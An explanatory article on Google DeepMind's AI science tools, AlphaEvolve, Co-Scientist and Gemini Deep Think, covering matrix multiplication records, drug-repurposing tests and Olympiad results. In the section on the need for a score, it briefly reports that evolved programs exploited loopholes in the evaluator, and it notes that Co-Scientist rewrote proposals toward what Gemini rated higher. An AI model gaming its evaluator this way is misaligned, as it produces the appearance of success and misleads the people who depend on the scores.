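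Over 15 rounds of edits, Gemini added random noise to help the program explore, a penalty that pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers, and another penalty on very large weights. Versions of the program set records for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, for example, the number of multiplications fell from 93 to 90. AlphaEvolve only equalled the existing records of 23 for two 3×3 matrices and 93 for two 5×5 matrices.

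Anyone can check these results without trusting Gemini, by multiplying out the 48 products and seeing whether they give the right answer. This makes AlphaEvolve's output easier to check than AlphaFold's, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How new was the 48-multiplication method?

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presented the result as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting". The setting matters because, as MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, pointed out, Shmuel Winograd's 1968 work already gave a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46, using some divisions by 2, and Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the divisions.

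All three methods require a × b to equal b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general. The methods therefore don't work on blocks of a larger matrix, and the saving doesn't compound in the same way. Novikov and colleagues acknowledged such methods in a footnote. Their record is for methods that can be applied recursively, which are the ones that matter for large matrices. MaplePrimes objected that the main text could easily mislead readers, and it probably did.

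DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a specialised system for this kind of problem, had already found a method with only 47 multiplications in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, but it doesn't carry over to ordinary numbers. There may also have been an earlier claim to 48. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions the announcement of "a previous similar result" but doesn't discuss how similar it was. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers. It lists 47 as an unsolved problem and reports that few people believe 48 is the limit.

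AlphaEvolve's version also had practical drawbacks. Its weights included the imaginary number √−1, even when the matrices contained only ordinary numbers. According to a count on MaplePrimes, it needed 1,264 additions before optimisation, while Strassen's method applied twice needed 318 before optimisation and 132 after.

Mathematicians have fixed much of this. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to turn the method into an equivalent one with only rational weights. That version needed 315 operations besides the 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 315 to 204. For large n × n matrices, its best variant takes about 5.67 × n^2.7925 operations, and a comparable variant of Strassen's method takes about 5 × n^2.8074. If one ignores the smaller terms,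 the new method needs fewer operations only once the matrices have several thousand rows. Most software will probably use neither. According to MaplePrimes, the ordinary method usually runs fastest because it uses the computer's memory better.

### A lower exponent, and then a much lower one

Both 2.7925 and 2.8074 are well above the theoretical record. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had shown that ω is below 2.3755, and by 2025 the best bound was 2.371339. The methods behind these bounds are useful only for impractically large matrices, but the value of ω is one of the main open questions in theoretical computer science.

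*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, to 2.371177. Existing theory had reduced the task to an optimisation problem in which any valid solution proves a bound on ω. The researchers reformulated this problem so that modern hardware could handle about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000, and they designed a new program to solve it. This lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the program, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162. AlphaEvolve therefore contributed roughly two fifths of a very small gain. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the bound slightly further, to 2.371159, with a different optimisation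 procedure.

That same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The improvement is more than 700 times as large as the one AlphaEvolve had helped with. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a 13-page argument, also formalized in the Lean language, that doesn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm.

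*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) divides the history of the problem into inventing new frameworks for bounding ω and finding better solutions within a framework. AlphaEvolve did the second kind of work. Dupont and colleagues could give it a number to lower because earlier mathematicians had built a framework that produced one. The 9/4 proof started instead from identities for multiplying polynomials, and it is hard to see how an evaluator scoring solutions to the old optimisation problem could have led to them.

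### Other open problems

The white paper also covers more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. AlphaEvolve started from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known solution for about 75 per cent of the problems and beat it for about 20 per cent. Many of the solutions it matched may already be the best possible.

The improvements varied widely in size. For the "kissing number" problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, a new record. In one packing problem, it fit a set of hexagons inside a larger hexagon with an edge of 3.942, down from 4. But on a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős about how much two sets of whole numbers must overlap, it only lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

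Such a result usually settles only one side of a question. One problem in the set concerns a constant that mathematicians knew to lie between 1.28 and about 1.5098. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 1.5053 by finding a suitable function. Finding more functions can't raise the lower bound, because that requires a proof that covers every possible function, and AlphaEvolve is a tool for finding examples.

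In a larger study, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They deliberately reported failures and problems they had tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several, but fell short of them in others. The researchers thought experts using traditional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements. The advantage of AlphaEvolve was that they could set up a typical problem in a few hours at most and work through many of them.

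They also tried the harder task of asking for one program that solves a problem at every size. Their best example involved Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set is a set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. Arithmetic in the grid wraps around at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, but the previous bound had an error term that could grow with p. Deep Think, the Gemini mode that spends more computation on reasoning, then proved the result, and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal proofs, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof,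 so the researchers checked it themselves.

Work on the related Nikodym sets went less smoothly. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction, but it was so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analysing it. The researchers simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and arrived at a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.

In two dimensions, on a grid with q values in each direction, mathematicians already knew how to leave about q^1.5 points out of a Nikodym set. AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then ran it again and told it only that q^1.5 was possible. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result.

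The large effect of this one line of advice was part of a pattern. Experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did, so it is hard to say how much of a discovery to credit to AlphaEvolve and how much to its user. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it is very good at making discoveries that were already within reach, but for which nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new insight.

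The examples AlphaEvolve finds can be useful inside a proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using it to find structures that give new results in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The researchers stressed that a discovery in a field like this needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert who can vouch for it.

### DNA, power grids and quantum circuits

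From the start, Google also used AlphaEvolve outside mathematics, on its own data centres, its chips and the training of Gemini. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the year after the announcement, adds several scientific results. Most improve existing software, so how impressive they are depends on how good that software already was.

In genetics, AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that scientists already used to correct errors in the output of DNA sequencing machines. The improvement cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent, and the sequencing company PacBio said that its instruments became meaningfully more accurate. Google DeepMind does not give the error rates, so it is unclear how many mistakes this prevents.

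AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network designed for power grids. Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should generate, at the lowest cost, without breaking the grid's physical limits. Google had trained the neural network to propose solutions, but only 14 per cent were feasible. AlphaEvolve's changes raised the figure to over 88 per cent, which greatly reduced the need for further processing. This is a big improvement on Google's earlier network, but it doesn't show that the new one is better than the conventional software operators could use instead.

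In quantum computing, AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor. They had a tenth of the error of circuits that researchers had already optimised by conventional means, which makes this a better comparison. The circuits made it possible to run complex simulations on Willow, though Google DeepMind said that algorithms exceeding what classical computers can do were still in the future. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes later work that uses teams of agents and formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

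DeepConsensus and the power-grid network are both narrow systems. A general model improved them by rewriting their code, but the narrow systems still perform the tasks.

### The need for a score

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answer. Novikov and colleagues therefore excluded tasks that need manual experiments and concentrated on mathematics, computer science and the optimisation of computer systems. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial version, likewise asks customers for working code and measures of improvement.

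A score may not be enough to guide the search unless it also reflects partial progress. For example, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for an arrangement of cylinders in which every one touches every other. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but this doesn't change as two cylinders move closer together until they touch. The researchers got better results, faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. They also had to guard against programs that exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

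Writing a good evaluator can therefore be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals as early results exposed constraints they hadn't thought to state. Georgiev and colleagues reported a few hours, but this may not contradict the study, because they were describing the time to set up a typical problem, and many of their problems came from the literature with a known number to improve.

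AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as how simple a program is, but those grades are only as reliable as the model.

AlphaEvolve needs less data than DeepMind's older method, because Gemini can already write programs and nobody has to train a new network for each problem. But it still needs the clear measure of success that Hassabis looked for. A biologist with a new idea about what causes a disease has no program that can score it, and may need months in the laboratory to test it.

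## How does Co-Scientist work, and have its hypotheses held up?

Co-Scientist is Google's attempt to use Gemini on questions that have no evaluator. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggestions for testing them. The ranking is based on Gemini's own judgement, and researchers have published laboratory tests of the hypotheses in only a few cases.

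Gottweis, Weng and colleagues first described the system in a February 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*. Nature published the peer-reviewed version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, on 19 May 2026.

### From a goal to a ranked list

One of the team's example goals is to find a new hypothesis about ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The goal concerns the nuclear pore complex, a gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell, and the idea that phosphate groups attached to its proteins could cause the disease. A goal can be this short or come with a long document and many papers.

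Co-Scientist first turns the scientist's goal into a research plan, which sets out what the scientist wants, what limits apply and how to judge a proposal. By default, a proposal should fit the goal, be plausible, contain something new and be testable with the scientist's means. The system also screens goals for danger, and the team tested this screening with deliberately harmful goals.

A supervisor agent then splits the work into tasks, puts them in a queue and divides the computing power among six other agents. All of them are Gemini with different instructions and tools, and they work in parallel:

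- The generation agent produces the first proposals. It searches the web for papers and reads them, stages debates between imaginary experts, and looks for chains of smaller assumptions that would add up to a discovery if each were true.
- The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It starts with a quick review to discard weak ideas, then checks the survivors against the literature. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into its separate assumptions and examines each one alone, because a false assumption is easy to miss inside a persuasive argument.
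- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which proposals compete in pairs.
- The proximity agent measures how similar the proposals are to each other. This helps to remove duplicates, and it lets the ranking agent match similar ideas against each other.
- The evolution agent writes new proposals based on the leading ones, by combining them, simplifying them, filling gaps with further reading or deliberately moving away from them. It never overwrites the originals, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea without beating it in the tournament.
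- The meta-review agent reads all the reviews and debates, looks for faults that keep coming up, and adds this feedback to the other agents' prompts. At the end it writes an overview of the most promising directions.

The cycle then repeats. As with AlphaEvolve, it does not retrain Gemini, and all the progress is in the text passed from one round to the next. In *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, Meares (2026) groups the agents into three phases, starting with generating ideas and then debating them.

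The scientist using Co-Scientist can step in at any point to narrow the goal, review a proposal or enter their own idea in the tournament. This flexibility makes it harder to say who deserves credit for a good result.

### The Elo tournament

The ranking method comes from chess. Each proposal enters with an Elo rating of 1200. When proposal A meets proposal B, their ratings R_A and R_B give A's expected chance of winning:

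E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change.

Suppose A has a rating of 1200 and B has 1300. The exponent is 100/400, or 0.25, and 10^0.25 is about 1.78, so A's expected chance is 1/2.78, or 36 per cent. If A wins, and K is set for illustration at 32, a common value in chess, A gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and B loses the same number. Their ratings are then about 1220 and 1280, which gives A an expected chance of 42 per cent in a rematch. If A had lost, it would have dropped only about 12 points, because B was already the favourite.

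Co-Scientist devotes most of its effort to matches between top-ranked proposals. For these, the ranking agent runs a debate of several turns about which proposal is more novel, more likely to be correct and easier to test. Lower-ranked proposals get a single comparison. New proposals also get priority, so a good one added late can rise quickly in the ranking.

In Co-Scientist, Gemini picks the winner of each match between proposals, whereas in chess the rules determine who won. A high rating therefore means that Gemini usually picked a proposal over others from the same run, and all of them could be wrong.

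Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against correct answers on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. Gemini's judgements are evidently some guide to the truth, at least for questions that experts have already answered. Open research questions are harder to judge because the evidence needed to settle them may not exist yet.

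The team also asked seven experts to write 15 open research goals in their own fields and give their best guesses at the solutions. Co-Scientist's ratings rose the longer it ran, eventually passing those of other AI models and the experts' guesses. This is weak evidence that it had better ideas than the experts, because the ratings came from Gemini, and Co-Scientist had spent the whole run rewriting its proposals into forms that Gemini rated higher.

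Experts also assessed the results for 11 of the goals, which avoids this problem because their ratings didn't rely on Elo. They gave Co-Scientist an average rank of 2.36, where 1 was best, and average scores out of 5 of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. These were better than the averages for the other models, though Co-Scientist was far from always ranked first. With so few goals, changing one or two ratings could have altered the order.

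### Drugs for leukaemia

The team asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. This is called drug repurposing. A drug that doctors already prescribe has been through safety trials, so it can reach new patients sooner than a new drug.

Six specialists in blood diseases and cancer read 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for repurposing drugs, formatted like part of an American grant application, and rated most of them well. To select candidates for the laboratory, the researchers combined Co-Scientist's assessments with an outside database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive. Cancer specialists then chose what to test from a shortlist, so any success in the laboratory partly reflects their judgment.

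The experiments used leukaemia cell lines, which are cancer cells that keep growing in a dish. Researchers exposed the cells to different doses of each drug to find its IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' viability. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, which doctors already used for melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar.

Gottweis and colleagues acknowledged that binimetinib was in a group of candidates that already had some laboratory evidence that they worked against this leukaemia, so they asked for a second group without such evidence. One drug in the second group, KIRA6, blocks a protein that helps cells respond to a build-up of badly folded proteins. Its IC50 was 13 nanomolar in one cell line, 517 in another and 817 in a third.

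KIRA6 is the more interesting result, but the least sensitive cells needed about 60 times as much of it as the most sensitive ones, so it may work well against only some leukaemias. It is also a laboratory compound, not an approved drug, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

The preprint has no comparison group of drugs chosen by specialists without Co-Scientist. The experiments show that the system can help people find compounds that work against leukaemia cells in a dish, but not that it does this better than specialists on their own. Many compounds that pass this kind of test later fail in patients.

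Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, a catalogue entry on the Nature version, lists drug combinations as well as single drugs. It also describes their effect on the cancer cells as selective, which matters because a general poison would also have a low IC50.

### Targets for liver scarring

The liver test did include a comparison with a human. Liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, contributes to about a million deaths a year and has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the genes themselves.

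Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), which pack DNA more tightly; DNMT1, which maintains chemical marks on DNA; and BRD4, which helps cells read genes. Gary Peltz of Stanford, the paper's senior author, reviewed the literature and picked two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. He had good reason to pick EZH2, since drugs that block it had already reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment.

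The researchers tested both sets of targets on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue that they grew from human stem cells. They placed 10,000 immature liver cells in each small well and, three days later, added TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring. The cells glowed when they made a main component of scar tissue, and a dye marked each nucleus. This let the team measure scarring and notice if a drug was simply killing the cells.

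Some organoids received no TGFβ, and others received TGFβ without a drug. The same group had already found that three of the 25 drugs reduced scarring, so including them tested whether the method could detect a drug that worked. The image analysis covered 16,333 organoids.

Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked scarring at doses that did not poison the cells. These were vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor, and all three BRD4 inhibitors. The DNMT1 inhibitor failed and was toxic. The drugs against Peltz's two targets also failed, and organoids given those drugs looked much like those given TGFβ alone.

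Vorinostat, which American regulators had already approved as a cancer drug, also reduced TGFβ's effects on the cells' DNA packaging by 91 per cent. Like the BRD4 inhibitors, it increased the amount of working liver tissue. Co-Scientist had suggested finding out how the drugs worked by measuring gene activity in individual cells, which was sensible advice but is a standard technique. The researchers did this for 613,826 cells.

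Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics as saying that the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic" and that there was "nothing new here". Peltz replied that two of the three drugs the AI chose had shown promise, while neither of his own choices had, even though his had more evidence behind them.

O'Reilly and Peltz can both be right, because O'Reilly was objecting to a claim of novelty, while Peltz was defending Co-Scientist's ability to choose well among ideas already in the literature. That ability would be valuable because researchers have far more plausible targets than they can test.

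But five targets are too few to establish such an ability. If two of the five were going to work no matter who picked them, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is 3 in 10. One scientist also made all the human picks, and he knew that he was providing the comparison. Google gave Peltz a small amount of money for the tests, and several of the paper's authors worked there.

Guan and colleagues added each drug to the organoids at the same time as TGFβ, so this part of the study shows that the drugs can prevent scarring, but most patients already have scars when they are diagnosed. The researchers also noted that many fibrosis treatments had looked promising before failing in clinical trials, which they blamed on poor laboratory models. Their organoids may be better than the older models, but only a trial in patients can show whether vorinostat treats fibrosis.

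### A question about bacteria

In the best-known test, which involved no new experiment, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested whether Co-Scientist would arrive at a discovery about bacteria that they had made but not yet published. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years.

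Their question concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can travel between cells by using phages. The stretches that Penadés studied build their own heads but have no tails, and the puzzle was how nearly identical copies of them got into very different species of bacteria.

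The team had found that these elements pick up tails from different phages. A head with a new kind of tail can enter a new kind of bacterium. This matters in medicine because DNA that moves between bacteria can carry genes that help them cause disease or resist antibiotics. Co-Scientist took about two days to produce its proposals, and its top-ranked one was essentially the team's own explanation.

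An unpublished answer makes a good test because Gemini could not have been trained on it, but part of this one was already in print. In 2023 the same group published a paper on how these elements take tails from phages to spread, and the researchers gave Co-Scientist that paper along with the question. In *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, a commenter concluded that the system had combined what it was given rather than produced something entirely new.

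Penadés largely agreed. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, adding that the system had put the bits together. Still, the published work had left a real gap. In 2023 the researchers believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements could also use tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer more easily because, like a colleague new to the problem, it didn't share the assumption that had held the researchers back.

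The way the question was posed probably helped as well. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote it, and they chose which background material to include. They could have given hints unintentionally, because they had learned from a decade of work which question to ask and which earlier paper was relevant, and a scientist who is still stuck wouldn't know either.

Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' ten years is misleading. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* presents the case as a mystery that took humans a decade to solve, but those years included laboratory work. Co-Scientist proposed an explanation and did no experiments. People knew the explanation was correct only because Penadés's group had already done the experiments.

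Penadés told the BBC that Co-Scientist had produced four more hypotheses, all of which made sense. He said his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If experiments confirm that hypothesis, it will be much better evidence of originality than the match with a known answer, because nobody in the laboratory could have steered the system towards it.

### What changed in the Nature paper

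The Nature paper came out 15 months after the preprint and used the same three case studies. Its main scientific addition was the work on leukaemia drug combinations, so it did not add much evidence. However, independent reviewers had examined the case studies before publication.

Nature published the Co-Scientist paper on the same day as a paper on Robin, a competing system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) pointed out that both groups presented only biological data, although Google expected Co-Scientist to be useful in physics too, and that their hypotheses were mostly simple, such as that one drug will work for one disease. Such hypotheses are the easiest to check, since a laboratory can buy the drug and try it, while a new theory of how a disease begins could take years to test.

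Robin could analyse the results of experiments, which this version of Co-Scientist did not do. Clinical Laboratory International reported that one of Robin's agents analysed two kinds of laboratory data and reached conclusions that human analysts later confirmed. According to Nature Asia, both teams stressed that a scientist would always be involved.

Both papers also called for better access to negative and unpublished results. Scientists rarely publish experiments that fail, so Co-Scientist can propose an idea that laboratories have already tried and abandoned. Gottweis and colleagues added that it relies mainly on papers that are free to read and may miss important earlier work. Its novelty check can therefore pass a hypothesis that was first proposed in a paywalled paper.

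Google was making proposals much easier to produce by giving selected research groups access to Co-Scientist and through its Hypothesis Generation tool. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July discussion with ten of the laboratory's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method takes a moment to check, but testing each of Co-Scientist's suggestions for the liver required weeks of growing tissue. If the number of proposals grows much faster than the number of laboratories, scientists will have to rely more on the Elo ranking to decide what to test, and the ranking has less outside evidence to support it than any other part of the system.

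### Connecting Co-Scientist to experiments

Google's next version addressed some of this by letting Co-Scientist learn from results. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes an extension that covers research from hypothesis to finished manuscript. The extension runs its own experiments in code and works with laboratories on physical ones.

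In materials science, the team connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, a process in which hot gases react and leave a thin film on a surface. The team wanted a safe way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials only a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled a known MXene in important ways, but the researchers still needed experiments to confirm its atomic structure.

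A simpler task went better. Deep Think took minutes to adapt growth recipes for three single-layer semiconductors to a laboratory's equipment, and all three grew on the first attempt. Chemists already knew how to make these materials, so the benefit was avoiding the usual trial and error when a recipe moves to a new laboratory.

Like the test with Penadés, the biology test used unpublished results. Researchers had engineered *E. coli* bacteria whose colonies spread in different patterns depending on the dose of a chemical called IPTG. Co-Scientist saw only a few images and had to predict the patterns at other doses. Its predictions matched the laboratory's measurements numerically. This test was stricter in one respect than the phage question, because errors in a colony's predicted size or shape can be measured, whereas in the phage question somebody had to judge whether two explanations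 in words were the same.

In computer science, Co-Scientist designed a way to organise extra computation so that a model answers medical questions better. The design beat six frontier models on two versions of HealthBench, a test of how well AI handles conversations about health. Doctors who did not know which system wrote each answer also found less potential for harm in its answers. HealthBench provides a score, so on this task Co-Scientist had the kind of feedback that AlphaEvolve depends on.

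The reactor is a bigger departure from DeepMind's earlier science, because AlphaFold 2 took no action in the world. In the MXene work, a general model designed a chemical process that a machine then carried out, although people still helped run the equipment.

The extension can also write complete research papers. In a double-blind study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of such papers. The study found that Co-Scientist's reliability modules, which are meant to catch errors, reduced both invented claims and plagiarism. It did not measure whether the papers were worth publishing. *Conjecture Machines* had warned the month before that peer review would need new approaches to keep functioning, and a system that writes whole papers will give reviewers more to read.

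## How did a general model replace specialised systems at the Mathematical Olympiad?

Mathematical proof falls between the problems AlphaEvolve can handle and those that need Co-Scientist, because a finished proof can be checked without a laboratory but an unfinished one has no score that rises as it improves. It is also the field where Google DeepMind switched most suddenly from specialised systems to a general model. In July 2024, two of its specialised systems together came within a point of the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A year later, a version of Gemini reached that standard.

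### The contest

The IMO has taken place almost every year since 1959. Each country sends up to six students who have not yet started university. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems drawn from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Judges mark the proof, so a correct answer alone earns few points. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), 67 of the 630 contestants won gold in 2025.

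The contest is a good test of AI because its problems are new, as the proteins at CASP were.

### Two specialised systems in 2024

DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the 2024 Olympiad's geometry problems and AlphaProof for all the others, as described in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even would start from the assumptions that a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. The goal is to show that a + b is twice a whole number. AlphaProof works towards the goal by issuing commands called tactics. One tactic proposes m + n as the whole number, which changes the goal to a + b = 2(m + n). Another substitutes the values of a and b, which leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and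 a third proves this equation with basic algebra. A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof and accepts or rejects it.

Finding a proof is like finding a line of play in Go, with tactics as the moves and the kernel checking whether the proof is valid. AlphaProof learned with the same method as DeepMind's game-playing programs, by attempting huge numbers of problems and reinforcing whatever led to an accepted proof.

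Geometry got its own system because many geometry proofs depend on adding something to the figure. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, you can join the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This makes two smaller triangles with matching sides, so the two angles must be equal. In AlphaGeometry, a language model proposes additions like this, and a conventional program deduces everything it can from the enlarged figure. If the deductions don't reach the goal, the model proposes something else. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that the first AlphaGeometry trained on over 100 million computer-generated problems and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads.

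Gemini was already part of both AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, according to DeepMind's July 2024 announcement. A specially trained Gemini model translated problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof a large library to practise on. The language model in AlphaGeometry 2 was also a Gemini model, though DeepMind trained it from scratch on geometry. The rest of each system could do only one kind of mathematics.

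The two systems solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Unlike student contestants, they had experts translate the problems into the formal languages first, and their computation took two to three days.

### One general model in 2025

In 2025 DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which both read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. It solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

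The IMO's coordinators graded these proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. They confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the model or how DeepMind had run it, so the public has only DeepMind's word that the model kept to the time limit and had no outside help.

OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, also with a language model that worked in prose. The company had not taken part in the official process, and three former gold medallists graded the model's proofs. Willison noted in a blog post that both models solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on problem 6, which is meant to be the hardest.

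Luong and Lockhart attribute the result partly to parallel thinking. A typical reasoning model writes one long chain of thought, and if it takes a wrong turn early on, it may spend most of its time on an approach that cannot work. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before giving its final answer. Luong and Lockhart do not explain how the model decides which solutions to keep. In AlphaProof, the kernel could reject a bad proof, but Deep Think had no such check during the contest and had to judge its own arguments.

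DeepMind also trained this version further using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The training data featured multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. DeepMind gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included some general hints on how to approach the IMO in its instructions.

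### How general was the "advanced version"?

These additions may mean that DeepMind had built another specialised system, this time from Gemini. A student who took the exam with a file of model solutions would have an advantage.

Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher, said that a Deep Think system could get the same score without the file of solutions or the IMO hints, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. His statement does not cover the extra training on mathematics, and nobody outside Google has repeated the test.

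The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5 per cent, so some combination of parallel thinking, training and computing time made a big difference. However, an outside team also solved five of the six problems by putting Gemini 2.5 Pro and other ordinary models in a scaffold that checked and refined their proofs.

The same kind of model's results outside the Olympiad are better evidence that it was general. In September 2025 an advanced version of Deep Think reached gold level at the world finals of the main university programming contest and solved a problem that no human team solved (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, then used a Deep Think model with the same extra training and a similar collection of solutions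 for research in computer science, economics and physics. AlphaProof could not have attempted any of these problems without a version written in Lean.

The public got a weaker version of the Olympiad model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that this version was good at precise computation and at using background knowledge, and could be a helpful research assistant, but showed limited creativity and sometimes had trouble with citations.

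The "advanced version" was a general model trained heavily on mathematics. It was less ordinary than "Gemini wins gold" suggests, but DeepMind had not made the model any less general to get the score, which is the main difference from 2024.

### Full marks in 2026, but no Google score

Google does not seem to have announced a result for the 2026 Olympiad, which ended in Shanghai on 20 July. News reports from that week mention Google only for its scores in earlier years. It may not have taken part, or it may have done so without publishing a result.

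Others did publish results. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42. The model is the lightest of a family of three made by RedNote, a Chinese social media company. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. The investor Deedy Das said that four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, also got full marks when he tested them privately on the problems.

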